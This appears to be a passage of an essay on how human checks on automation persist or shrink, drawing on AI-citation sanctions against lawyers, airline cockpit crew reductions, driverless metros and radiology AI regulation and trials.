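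The penalties alone may be too small to justify careful checking. Only 158 of the 587 American cases involving lawyers record a payment of more than a dollar, and the median of those payments is $3,000. If checking a brief takes an hour that a lawyer could bill at $300, a $3,000 penalty justifies the check only when an unchecked brief has more than a 10% chance of leading to one. At a 1% chance, the total damage would have to exceed $30,000 to justify the check.

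A New York judge ended a case over a lawyer's false citations and then ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. About a fifth of the American lawyers' cases led to a professional sanction, and in one of them an appeals court suspended the lawyers from practising before it for six months. But judges in several cases said they would probably have been more lenient if the lawyers had admitted the problem promptly. Such leniency rewards lawyers for admitting mistakes, but it also slightly weakens their incentive to check for them.

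A signature also doesn't prove that the signer had time to read the document. In a Delaware federal case, three lawyers broke professional rules by filing a brief that cited authorities invented by AI, but the judge fined only two of them. The third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

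Delegating only a small piece of work does not prevent these errors either. A senior English prosecutor cited a nonexistent case in the High Court. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes the Guardian, which understood that the case came from an AI answer to an internet search. At the other extreme, an English police officer had Microsoft's Copilot write a whole victim statement and asked for one that would bring the highest sentence. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the officer lost frontline duties.

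Some courts have added a human check. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), one American state's rules now require filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. The appeals court that suspended the lawyers also required their firm to certify its filings for two years. Another federal appeals court considered requiring certification from everyone but decided against it. Lawyers were already responsible for what they signed, so these rules mostly spell out a check they should have been making.

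### Software in place of reviewers

Firms can also respond to an error by automating the check. The Amazon executive who announced the reset called the extra reviews temporary and promised "more durable solutions" that would combine fixed rules with AI-driven safeguards. Eric Brandwine, a senior engineer in Amazon's security division, argues that people who review AI agents soon stop paying attention (The Next Web, *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*). Replit's separated databases and Claude Code's automated approvals also reduce reliance on human reviewers.

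This makes sense for errors that software can recognise. Free Law Project, the non-profit Hicks writes for, offers free tools that compare citations with real court records. Such a tool can look up every case in a brief and should flag any that are invented.

Judging whether a real case supports the argument is harder to automate. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a November 2026 Delaware court ruling on a lawyer who had taken the quotation marks off invented quotations but left the false statements of law in the brief. Someone has to read the cases to catch that. If software removes the invented cases first, judges will catch fewer lawyers who signed without reading, and other lawyers will have less reason to worry about doing the same.

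## Airline cockpits and train cabs

AI agents are too new to show whether human involvement can last for decades, but airliners and metro trains have had capable automatic controls for much longer. Airlines cut the cockpit crew from five to two and have kept it at two for about forty years. Some metros have removed the driver, while others with similar technology still have one.

### From five people to two

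*Concept of Operations for RCO/SPO*, by Matessa, Strybel and colleagues, lists five people in the cockpit of a typical 1950s airliner: a captain, a first officer (the co-pilot), a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator.

Radio operators were the first to leave the cockpit. Kahn recalls in *History of Trans-Oceanic Navigation and Communication at Seaboard* that one American airline needed them in 1947 to exchange Morse code with distant ground stations. In the early 1950s the airline bought radios that let pilots speak to those stations themselves, and the radio operators' jobs ended.

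Navigators took longer to replace. They found the aircraft's position over the ocean by measuring the height of stars with a sextant. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved a radar-based alternative in 1961, which according to the Pan Am Historical Foundation began to make navigators redundant. Seaboard tested such a system and rejected it because its electronics overheated and smooth water could cause radar errors. It then rejected a radio-based system as unreliable. Inertial navigation, which tracks the aircraft's own movements, finally worked. By the end of 1970, every Seaboard aircraft had two such units and the airline had no navigators left.

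Regulation protected the job of the flight engineer, who monitored the engines, fuel and other systems. McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981), in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, give a chronology of the dispute. In 1948, US regulators required a flight engineer on every airliner with a take-off weight above 80,000 pounds (about 36 tonnes). The rule covered the DC-6, which had entered service a year earlier with a cockpit designed for two. In 1965, the FAA replaced the weight limit with an assessment of the crew's workload. It approved the DC-9 for two pilots that year and the Boeing 737 in 1967.

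Pilots' unions kept a third person in the cockpit of some 737s. In 1970, federal arbitrators told United Airlines to fly the 737 with a crew of three throughout its next union contract, although they thought two should eventually be enough. Pilots at Wien, another American airline, went on strike in 1977 over the loss of the third cockpit position and accepted a crew of two in 1979. By then, United and Western were the only US airlines still flying the 737 with three.

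In 1980, the FAA approved a larger DC-9 to fly with two pilots. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a large American union, objected, and the argument reached the White House. President Reagan appointed three experts, including McLucas, a former head of the FAA, to settle the matter in 120 days. They held ten days of hearings, rode in cockpits, tried a simulator and reviewed the accident studies each side had produced.

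Supporters of three-person crews argued that a third person watching for other aircraft would help avoid collisions and that two pilots could become overloaded. Opponents replied that a third person with little to do would get bored and distract the others. Boeing's analysis of accident statistics favoured two-person crews, but an analyst at Western Airlines reclassified the causes of the accidents and got the opposite result. Individual pilots tended to trust whichever crew size they were used to.

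McLucas and colleagues concluded that two-person crews had a safety record at least as good as three-person crews, and that a third person on the new aircraft "would not be justified in the interest of safety". They noted that US airlines had made over four million scheduled passenger flights in 1980 without a fatal accident, 42% of them with two-person crews. Because neither crew size had a fatal accident, the 1980 record cannot show which was safer, but it made it hard to argue that two-person crews were dangerous.

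Boeing had wanted a two-person cockpit for its 757 and 767 to save weight and operating costs, according to Boeing's *767-300 Flight Deck*. The task force's finding allowed the two-person design. Older designs kept the flight engineer for longer. Aerospace Technology Institute's *Single Pilot Commercial Aircraft* (2021) lists a version of the Boeing 747 that entered service in 1983 with a flight engineer, and Smithsonian Magazine (2017) dates the end of the job to around the turn of the century, except on a few cargo aircraft.

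| Job | When it went | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| Radio operator | Early 1950s at Seaboard | Voice radio that pilots could use |
| Navigator | By the end of 1970 at Seaboard | Inertial navigation |
| Flight engineer | From 1965 on some new jets, around 2000 on most old ones | Simpler, more reliable systems that monitor themselves |

Two pilots, with a great deal of help from the aircraft, now do the work that once took five people. *Crewing Configuration for Single Pilot Operations* describes their job as largely supervising automation. On a normal flight they enter a route, altitude and speed, and the autopilot follows them while the pilots watch for trouble and change the plan when necessary. This is close to the middle level of delegation, and it has lasted through several generations of better technology, though with 60% fewer people in the cockpit.

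### Why airlines stopped at two

As cockpit crews shrank from five people to two, there was always someone on board who could take over if a pilot collapsed, but a single pilot would have nobody on board to take over. Matessa and colleagues therefore think that going from two to one will be much harder than the earlier cuts were, and may require ground staff who can help with difficult problems or direct the automation to land the aircraft.

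A study of US flights from 1993 to 1998 counted 39 cases in which illness left a crew member unable to do any flying duties, about one in every 2.2 million flying hours. Milder trouble is much more common. *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) describes a survey in which airline crew noticed "subtle incapacitation" in a colleague about twice in every 1,000 flight hours. The survey did not define the term, so the figure probably includes many tired pilots.

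The same report gives the best evidence that the second pilot changes outcomes. In American accident data from 1980 to 1989, scheduled airlines had 51 cases of pilot incapacitation, and the other pilot landed safely each time. Charter and similar flights had 32 cases and 32 deaths, all on aircraft with one pilot. Small charter aircraft differ from airliners in many other ways, and the records may omit lone pilots who recovered in time. But the 51 airliners probably could not have landed safely in the 1980s without a pilot able to fly them.

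The financial pressure to remove pilots has also been weaker than one might expect. *Single-pilot airline operations* (Harris, 2023) puts pilots at almost 7% of an airline's operating costs. Estimates of the saving from removing one pilot range from 2% to about 4% of the cost of a flight. In the payroll example, by contrast, human review made up at least two-thirds of the cost of the job.

Another estimate that Harris cites puts the saving from removing the second pilot at $1.25 million to $4.38 million per aircraft over 25 years, or at most about $175,000 a year. At a cost of $1 billion per crash in lives, property and lost business, the second pilot is worth that much if he prevents one crash in every 5,700 years of flying by one aircraft, or 17 million hours at 3,000 hours a year. A lone pilot would become completely incapacitated about four times in that period, assuming half the rate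 for a crew of two. The risk of incapacitation alone would therefore justify keeping the second pilot if more than one in four of those emergencies would otherwise end in a crash.

That calculation leaves out everything else the second pilot does, but it also shows how technology could weaken the case for keeping one. Since 2020, some small aircraft have had an approved system that chooses an airport and lands the plane if the pilot collapses. An equally dependable system for airliners would remove much of the benefit of carrying a second pilot in case the first falls ill.

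US regulations require at least two pilots on most commercial airlines, and British legislation requires the same for large public transport aircraft. Airlines under these rules cannot undercut their rivals by flying with one pilot. Smaller jets can often fly with one, and Rutten and colleagues explain that regulators accept this partly because a crash would kill fewer people.

### One pilot awake over the ocean

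Manufacturers have proposed a smaller step. Two pilots would take off and land together, but during the cruise one would fly alone while the other slept outside the cockpit. European regulators call this extended minimum-crew operations.

The manufacturers' case is reasonable. Very long flights already carry extra pilots so that some can sleep, and Matessa and colleagues estimate that a crew of three instead of four would cut pilot costs by 25% on those flights. Boeing expected airlines to need 612,000 new pilots between 2021 and 2040, so spare pilots may be hard to find. Lower fares could also increase demand for flights and preserve pilots' jobs overall. Werfelman (2018) reports that Joe Houghton, a training executive at Airbus, called a single pilot the probable "next logical step" but thought success would depend largely on public attitudes.

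The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research institutes to assess whether the cruise proposal could be as safe as flying with two pilots. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, combined existing research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two sets of simulator trials. Trials in an Airbus A320 simulator tested the effects of fatigue, boredom and waking up, while trials in an A350 simulator tested how crews handled normal flying and failures. The lone pilot's turn lasted 150 minutes, including the time needed to wake and brief the other pilot. Few pilots took part, so the trials were better suited to revealing problems than to measuring how often they would occur.

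Cross-checking was one of the main problems, because airline pilots continually check each other's decisions and a lone pilot has to check his own. In one A350 trial, a pilot facing a medical emergency chose the wrong airport for a diversion. The crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. Software can check predictable tasks, but Rutten and colleagues found no technology that could replace a second pilot's judgment in every situation.

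They also doubted that the aircraft could detect when its pilot was unwell. In an older simulator study, colleagues took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a pilot was subtly incapacitated. Cameras and other sensors cannot yet recognise as wide a range of symptoms as a person can, and a lack of inputs during a quiet cruise may only mean that the pilot has nothing to do. In the A320 trials, 80% of the crews reported high fatigue during the lone pilot's turn, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

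Waking the other pilot does not immediately restore a crew of two. People can remain groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking, a condition called sleep inertia. The A320 trials found no effect on how well crews handled an engine fire, but the woken pilot was already in the cockpit when the fire began. In the A350 trials, most participants had difficulty following the rule that the woken pilot should stay out of decisions for a fixed time, especially if that pilot was the captain. If the cabin lost pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot might have only 15 seconds to wake up, understand the danger and put on an oxygen mask.

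European regulators' guidance already lets one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes during the cruise, then take 20 minutes to recover, while the other flies. The proposal would lengthen the time one pilot can fly alone.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate an equal level of safety. This is weaker than finding the proposal dangerous. Manufacturers had not given them details of the systems meant to support a lone pilot, so they could not judge how well those systems would work. The conclusion still matters because airlines may not use a new arrangement until it meets the standard of the old one. Most companies do not have to meet such a requirement before they stop reviewing an AI agent's work.

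The report also found little economic benefit. Airlines would have to pay for new equipment, procedures and training, while most other costs would stay the same. They could save money by using smaller crews on long flights only if regulators raised the limit on how long two pilots may be on duty, and the researchers saw no sign of that. The 25% estimate differs because it assumes that long flights can operate with one fewer pilot. The duty limit therefore helps keep the second pilot in the cockpit by removing most of the savings from flying without one.

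EASA accepted the conclusion and chose to focus on "smart cockpit" technology that helps two pilots, such as systems that monitor their alertness. It left open the possibility of smaller crews if this equipment works well in normal service. This is a sensible way to collect evidence, but the equipment airlines install to help the second pilot may later justify removing that pilot.

Pilots' unions oppose any such change. On 30 November 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation, a worldwide group of unions, published *Safety Starts With 2*, which calls for at least two pilots throughout every flight. It argues that pilots cross-check each other, share work in an emergency and train the next generation of captains. ALPA adds that pilots sitting side by side communicate through nods and gestures, which someone on the ground would miss.

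The campaign is also openly about jobs, and warns that cabin crew and air traffic controllers could be next. ALPA's record gives some reason to be cautious about its safety claims, since it argued in 1981 that safety required a third crew member and airlines have flown very safely without one. But the EU researchers reached similar conclusions about cross-checking and incapacitation without sharing the unions' interest in pilots' jobs. The earlier dispute was also about whether two people could handle the workload, while the current proposal would remove the only backup pilot.

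### The FAA puts a pilot back

Regulators sometimes do bring back a human they had stopped requiring. In 1984, the FAA began granting exemptions that let some private pilots fly certain Cessna Citation business jets alone, although the aircraft's certificates required two pilots. It reasoned that no data specifically showed a loss of safety and that owners would gain flexibility and save money. It ended the exemptions in September 2026.

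The FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) gives three main reasons for ending the exemptions. A review that began in 2024 found incomplete and falsified records, improper tests of pilots, and training on the wrong kind of device. Thirteen of the 14 training providers in one category had lost their exemptions or failed to get them extended. The providers also did not stay in contact with the pilots they had approved, so a pilot might not know that the exemption he relied on had ended. Over 18 years, the affected jets had about twice the accident rate when flown by one pilot as other Citations designed and approved for a single pilot.

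The FAA also cited two recent crashes. In May 2025, a Citation crash near San Diego killed all six people aboard, and the FAA found that the pilot had received an improper test six months earlier. In December, another Citation flying without a qualified co-pilot crashed in North Carolina, killing all seven people aboard. Investigators had not determined the cause of either crash when the FAA published its notice.

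*Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the National Business Aviation Association and the owners' group Citation Jet Pilots questioned the decision and its immediate effect. Citation Jet Pilots also filed freedom-of-information requests for the underlying data. It had good reason to, because the FAA calculated accidents per aircraft rather than per hour flown. If the affected jets flew twice as many hours as the others, the two groups' hourly rates would be equal. The FAA also compared two groups of jets that were both flown with one pilot. The comparison suggests that the older jets are harder to fly alone, but it doesn't measure how much safer they are with two pilots.

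In October the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said the agency was willing to consider a new route to single-pilot flying through extra training and aircraft modifications, though he would still require an equal level of safety (Ryan 2026, *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path*). The FAA had not changed its policy or set a timetable. Newer Citations approved for one pilot can still fly with one, so the agency has restored the second pilot only in aircraft whose cockpits were not designed for single-pilot flying.

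### Four grades of automatic train

Trains are easier to operate than aircraft because they run on a fixed track and can usually stop if something goes wrong. Engineers divide metro automation into grades.

| Grade | What the train does by itself | What staff on board do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brakes if the driver passes a stop signal | Drive the train | London's Bakerloo line |
| 2 | Drives between stations and stops | Close the doors, start the train and handle problems from the cab | London's Victoria line |
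| 3 | Drives without anyone in the cab | Look after the doors and help in emergencies | London's Docklands Light Railway |
| 4 | Handles every part of a normal journey | Nothing, as staff need not be on board | Paris metro lines 1, 4 and 14 |

Victoria line trains have driven themselves between stations since the line opened in 1968. At each station, the driver checks the platform on screens, closes the doors and presses the start buttons. The train then accelerates, follows the signals and stops at the next station. A full journey takes a little over half an hour and includes 15 starts, so the driver decides when to start the train about every two minutes. The driver also deals with faults and passenger alarms, and can drive the train by hand if the automatic system fails.

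The driver's check interval has stayed at one station for 58 years, even though the trains and signalling are now much better. An AI agent that makes fewer mistakes can work longer between checks, but a metro train takes on new passengers at every stop, and someone or something has to make sure that nobody is caught in the doors. The driver decides little else, since the timetable and the control room determine where the train goes and when.

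Automation removed the guard from the Victoria line. When the line opened in 1968, its trains had only a driver, while other Tube trains also had a guard. By 2000 the rest of the Underground had stopped using guards too, including on lines where drivers still operated the trains by hand.

### Why some metros kept the driver

The Docklands Light Railway opened in London in 1987 with no driver's cab. An attendant on each train checks tickets and looks after the doors, and can drive if necessary. A new line can be built with suitable trains, signals, platforms and escape routes, and has no drivers to displace. Most driverless lines, including those in Copenhagen and Dubai, were driverless when they opened.

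The International Association of Public Transport counted 64 grade 4 metro lines in 42 cities in March 2018. The total is now certainly above 70, because Riyadh alone opened six in 2024 and 2025. Grade 4 lines are still a minority of the world's metro lines, but drivers are no longer the obvious choice for new lines.

Existing lines can also become driverless. Nuremberg converted one in 2010, and Paris converted line 1, which dates from 1900, by the end of 2012 and line 4 by early 2024. The Paris operator installed platform doors, bought new trains and moved drivers to other work. Unions in Paris are strong, so union opposition alone does not guarantee that drivers will stay. It can even strengthen the case for automation, since the driverless lines kept running during the long strikes of December 2019 while most of the network nearly stopped.

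London had a good opportunity to remove drivers from the Victoria line when it replaced the trains and signals around 2010, but it bought new trains with cabs, which may run until about 2050. The line already had software that drives the train. Removing the driver would also have required a way to protect people at the platform edge and a different plan for emergencies, so the cost of a retrofit includes much more than the software.

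Evacuation is particularly awkward on the Victoria line. Each track runs in its own tunnel, which is less than four metres wide and has no side walkway, so passengers have to leave through the end of the train and walk along the track. A driver can start organising this immediately, whereas staff from the nearest station would first have to make sure the power was off and then walk several hundred metres. The Paris lines mostly have wider tunnels with two tracks, which make a stopped train easier to reach.

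The British government pressed London to consider driverless trains when it rescued the city's transport budget during the Covid pandemic. A leaked analysis by Transport for London reportedly put the cost of converting the Underground at about £7 billion. If the network has 3,500 drivers and each costs £90,000 a year, including pension and taxes, removing all of them would save £315 million a year, and London would need about 22 years to recover the conversion cost, even without interest. If it had to put attendants on the trains to lead evacuations, much of the saving would disappear.

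The London unions also oppose driverless trains and can stop the network by striking. They have probably made conversion politically harder, but the engineering costs would be a serious obstacle even without union opposition. The Docklands railway shows that London will accept trains without a driver's cab when it does not have to rebuild an old line for them.

It is harder to show how much safer the driver makes the Victoria line. Driverless metros have run since the early 1980s and have spread since then, though they have had accidents. In June 2019, an automatic train in Yokohama left a terminus in the wrong direction and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen people. The operator put drivers on the trains when service resumed a few days later, then removed them within about three months, after it had corrected the fault.

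## Radiology

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical scans, often work only from images on a screen. Their job therefore looked easier to automate than flying a plane or driving a train, where the pilot or driver has to be on board in case something goes wrong. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years, or ten at most. Ten years later, American hospitals can't find enough radiologists.

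US training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology places in 2025, 4% more than the year before, and vacancy rates were at an all-time high, according to *AI isn't replacing radiologists* in Works in Progress. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts average pay at $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. A recruiting platform counted 7,469 open posts in May 2026, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. The number of working radiologists has grown by about 10% in a decade. Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has since said that he was speaking only about image analysis.

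The labour figures can't show whether that narrower claim is true. Radiologists could be in demand because AI reads scans badly, because the rules require a doctor even where AI reads them well, because the job includes other work, or because doctors keep ordering more scans. A much better model would directly remove only the first reason.

### From benchmark to hospital

Most radiology software does one task on one kind of scan, such as checking chest scans for lung nodules. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared over 700 such products. About 60% of them deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, conditions that account for a minority of the scans radiologists read. According to Works in Progress, accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points at a new hospital, and many developers test their software at only one hospital. One radiologist described a program that labelled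 surgical staples as bleeding.

Curtis Langlotz of Stanford says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that false alarms from detection software can also slow radiologists down, because they have to work out which findings are real. The American College of Radiology, the main US professional body, makes the same complaint in its *ACR Comment Letter Clinical AI Guidance* (2026). About 30% of US radiologists used AI routinely in 2025, according to Issue Number One, a news site at the City University of New York's journalism school.

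A much better model would remove this obstacle, and the part about single questions is already going out of date. Software from the company Aidoc drafts a full report from the images. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) describes a test on more than 20,000 cases, in which independent specialists judged reports without knowing which had started as AI drafts. In November 2026, the FDA gave similar software a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up review but does not permit sales, according to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). In both cases, a radiologist still has to sign the report that the software drafts.

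### Who may sign and who gets paid

The FDA treats most imaging software as an aid to a licensed doctor, who must read the scan and sign the report. Software that works alone has to meet a higher standard, including proof that it will reject scans it can't handle. AuntMinnie's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* reports that in 2020 the two main US radiology organisations asked the FDA to hold off on creating a route for autonomous products, arguing that such programs often did poorly on unfamiliar patients and equipment. That was a fair objection to the software of the time, but it would be much weaker against a model that did well across patients and equipment.

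The payment rules would not weaken in the same way. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. Suppose a hospital receives $40 for a reading and pays the radiologist $25. If it lets AI read the scan alone, it saves $25 but loses $40, so it has a financial reason to keep the radiologist however accurate the AI becomes. Federal law also requires a qualified doctor to interpret every mammogram (a breast X-ray), and doctors must generally read 960 every two years to stay qualified.

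Malpractice law gives hospitals another reason to keep a doctor involved. More than 38% of radiologists in a 2024 survey had faced at least one lawsuit, and diagnostic errors account for roughly a third of US malpractice payouts. Works in Progress reports that malpractice policies now often cover only readings that a licensed physician has "reviewed and authenticated". Unlike the general AI exclusions, this condition lets a hospital use AI and stay covered if a physician reviews the reading, but a hospital that lets software sign a report may have to pay for a mistake itself.

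Better AI would make such mistakes rarer. But insurers also fear one fault being repeated across many patients, and they would probably want several years of claims data before dropping the condition.

### Other work, and more scans

A 2012 study of radiologists at three hospitals found that they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. A Works in Progress essay takes this to mean that AI could replace only a small part of the job. One reader objected that the other 64% included teaching, hands-on procedures and even meals, and that conversations with colleagues took up only 17.8%. The reader has a point. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he used to read 150 to 200 studies in a night shift. In a ten-hour shift, that would be one every three or four minutes.

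Radiologists also advise doctors and carry out procedures. That work would still be needed if AI got better at reading images, but it doesn't require anyone to look at the images. A hospital could let AI read the scans and employ fewer radiologists to do the other work.

Growing demand, as an explanation, has the same limit. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General became 27% more productive on ordinary X-rays and 98% more productive on CT scans, which build a three-dimensional picture from many X-rays. No radiologists lost their jobs. Results came back faster, so doctors ordered more scans, and US imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Fear of lawsuits also increases demand, because a scan can protect the emergency doctor who orders it.

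More scans mean more work for radiologists only while a person has to read each one. If AI cleared 90% of scans alone and the number of scans doubled, radiologists would read a fifth as many as they do now. Demand explains why radiologists are busy, but extra scans lead to extra human readings because of the signature and payment rules.

### Software that reads alone

Some products already work without a radiologist or other specialist. The oldest is IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the back of the eye for damage from diabetes. The FDA authorised it in 2018 after a trial with 900 people at ten primary care clinics. *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System* (Abràmoff et al., 2018) reported that it caught 87% of the patients with more than mild damage and correctly cleared 91% of the others. It accepts only adults who have not already been diagnosed with this damage, and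 it must refer the patient to a specialist if the photographs are too poor to assess.

Digital Diagnostics, the maker of IDx-DR, carries product liability insurance and promises to reimburse a clinic for damage caused by a wrong result if the clinic followed the instructions. Medicare began paying for these AI-only readings in 2021. With liability and payment settled, a clinic no longer needed a specialist to look at every photograph. Eye specialists now see the patients the software refers. IDx-DR probably met little resistance because many people with diabetes had been skipping their eye examinations, so it took few readings away from anyone.

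ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, clears chest X-rays that it classifies as normal with high confidence and leaves the rest to radiologists. In a Finnish study of 9,579 past X-rays, described by Oxipit, it flagged 99.8% of the abnormal ones and cleared 36.4% of the normal ones. That works out to clearing about 18% of all the X-rays, including roughly ten abnormal ones. In a Danish hospital study reported by AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, ChestLink cleared 28% of the normal X-rays, or 7.8% of the total.

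The share depends heavily on the patients and on how cautious the cut-off is. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review of such systems, found an average of 42.3% and a range from 15% to 99.8%. The AI systems' sensitivity, the share of abnormal X-rays they flagged, averaged 97.8%. Estimates of radiologists' sensitivity ranged from 53.6% to 95.5%, but they come from different studies, covering different diseases and levels of experience.

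A clinic in Kaunas, Lithuania, that takes 110,000 chest images a year uses Oxipit's ChestLink in preventive check-ups for employees and drivers, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*. In Norway, however, Oxipit says a pilot uses ChestLink to write preliminary reports for radiologists. The Norwegian patients may be sicker than people at a routine check-up, but a product that can legally work alone in Europe is sometimes used as an assistant because the buyer prefers that.

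In September 2026, the Berlin company Vara obtained the first European certificate for AI that clears screening mammograms without a radiologist. Around 97% of screening mammograms are normal. Vara's software is allowed to report the clearly normal ones, and at least one radiologist reads each of the others. A second program monitors each site and returns all of that site's mammograms to radiologists if, for instance, the cancer detection rate moves outside set limits.

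In the main study behind the certificate, radiologists still read the images and chose when to use the AI, so the study did not test AI clearing mammograms alone, as The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out. The study covered 463,094 women in Germany and found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI support, compared with 5.7 without. Vara itself does not expect screening programmes to adopt autonomous clearing immediately, and national guidelines will determine whether they may.

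### One reader instead of two

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, so they can remove one and still have a doctor look at each image. American programmes normally use only one, so removing that radiologist would mean no doctor looks at the images.

The Swedish MASAI trial tested the European option. It randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to a system in which AI first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, about nine-tenths of the total, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software also marked areas to look at on the more suspicious images. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results. The raw counts are from *AI-supported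 mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (ecancer, 2026). The number of readings is from an earlier analysis of the first 80,000 women, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues).

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings | 82 (1.55 per 1,000 women) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000 women) |
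| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings per woman (first 80,000 women) | 1.16 | 2.08 |

The trial mainly tested whether using AI would lead to more cancers appearing between screenings, and it did not. ecancer presents the result as a 12% reduction, but the margin of error runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers found at screening may also have been harmless. In the earlier analysis, the AI group had 60 cancers that had not spread into surrounding tissue, compared with 38 in the other group. But radiologists did 44% fewer readings with no sign of worse results, which is strong evidence that most women did not need a second reader.

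The trial can't show whether the remaining reader is necessary, because every mammogram had one. Jessie Gommers, the trial's first author, gave this as the reason the results do not support replacing radiologists. Most of the readers were also highly experienced, so a novice working alone might do worse.

We can roughly estimate the value of the last human reader. In older studies with the same software, 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. If the same was true in the trial, the lone readers of mammograms with lower scores found one cancer in every 1,100 to 1,500 mammograms. At $10 a reading, finding each of those cancers would cost $11,000 to $15,000, which a health service could easily consider worth paying. If a better model left only a tenth as many cancers in the low-scoring group, the cost per cancer would rise to $110,000 or more, and a human reader would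 be much harder to justify. The reader would also be looking for cancers that appeared in fewer than one in 10,000 mammograms, and people are bad at watching for such rare events.

### Whether radiologists improve the AI's answer

Earlier software for reading mammograms did well in trials but disappointed in practice. The FDA approved the first such product in 1998, and Medicare paid radiologists about $7 extra per mammogram for using it. By 2010, radiologists used it on about 74% of US mammograms. In a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics, the seven that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies but did not find more cancer. A second human reader did better, catching more cancers while calling back slightly fewer women. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

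The software could also make radiologists miss cancers. In a 2004 experiment described by Works in Progress, 20 breast-screening specialists who saw the computer's prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a second group without prompts found 68% of them on the same films. The gap was largest when the software had missed the cancer, apparently because the specialists who used it took the lack of a prompt as reassurance.

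Radiologists still tend to follow newer software when it is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for 50 mammograms, some deliberately wrong. The least experienced readers gave the right rating about 80% of the time after a correct suggestion and 20% after a wrong one. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 45%. A radiologist who approves drafts from a very good AI will therefore probably catch fewer than half as many errors as her skill would suggest, unless something prompts her to read the images independently.

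Radiologists can also err by ignoring good advice. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' diagnoses on average, although information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and did not account for the fact that its predictions were based on the same image they had seen. The paper concludes that it is usually better to give each case either to a person or to the AI than to have a person decide with the AI's help. This fits the wider finding that people tend to make results worse once the AI is better than they are.

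MASAI is more encouraging because one radiologist with AI did at least as well as two without it. The AI also decided which images needed a second opinion, so the gain did not depend entirely on how well a radiologist judged the AI's advice.

### The New York proposal

Mitchell Katz runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States. At a forum in March 2026, he said the system could replace "a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if regulations allowed it. According to Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace*, he proposed that AI read breast images first and that radiologists check those it flagged as abnormal. Vara's certificate now permits something close to this in Europe.

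David Lubarsky, who heads another New York hospital group, supported Katz. He said that when AI gives a negative result for a woman not at high risk, it is wrong only about three times in 10,000. In the Swedish trial, about 16 women in 10,000 developed cancer between screenings, even with AI and at least one radiologist reading each scan. Some of those tumours had not been visible earlier, but the gap between the two figures is so large that Lubarsky's probably counts only mistakes that were discovered soon after screening.

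Radiologists responded angrily. One, Mohammed Suhail, told Radiology Business that readings by AI alone would immediately lead to patient harm and death. Quee (2026), in *Doctors Council Response to Comments Made by Mitch Katz*, objected on behalf of the union that represents doctors in Katz's hospitals. Suhail's prediction is too sweeping, since AI already clears some chest X-rays on its own in Europe. It is more plausible for complicated scans, where many things can be wrong.

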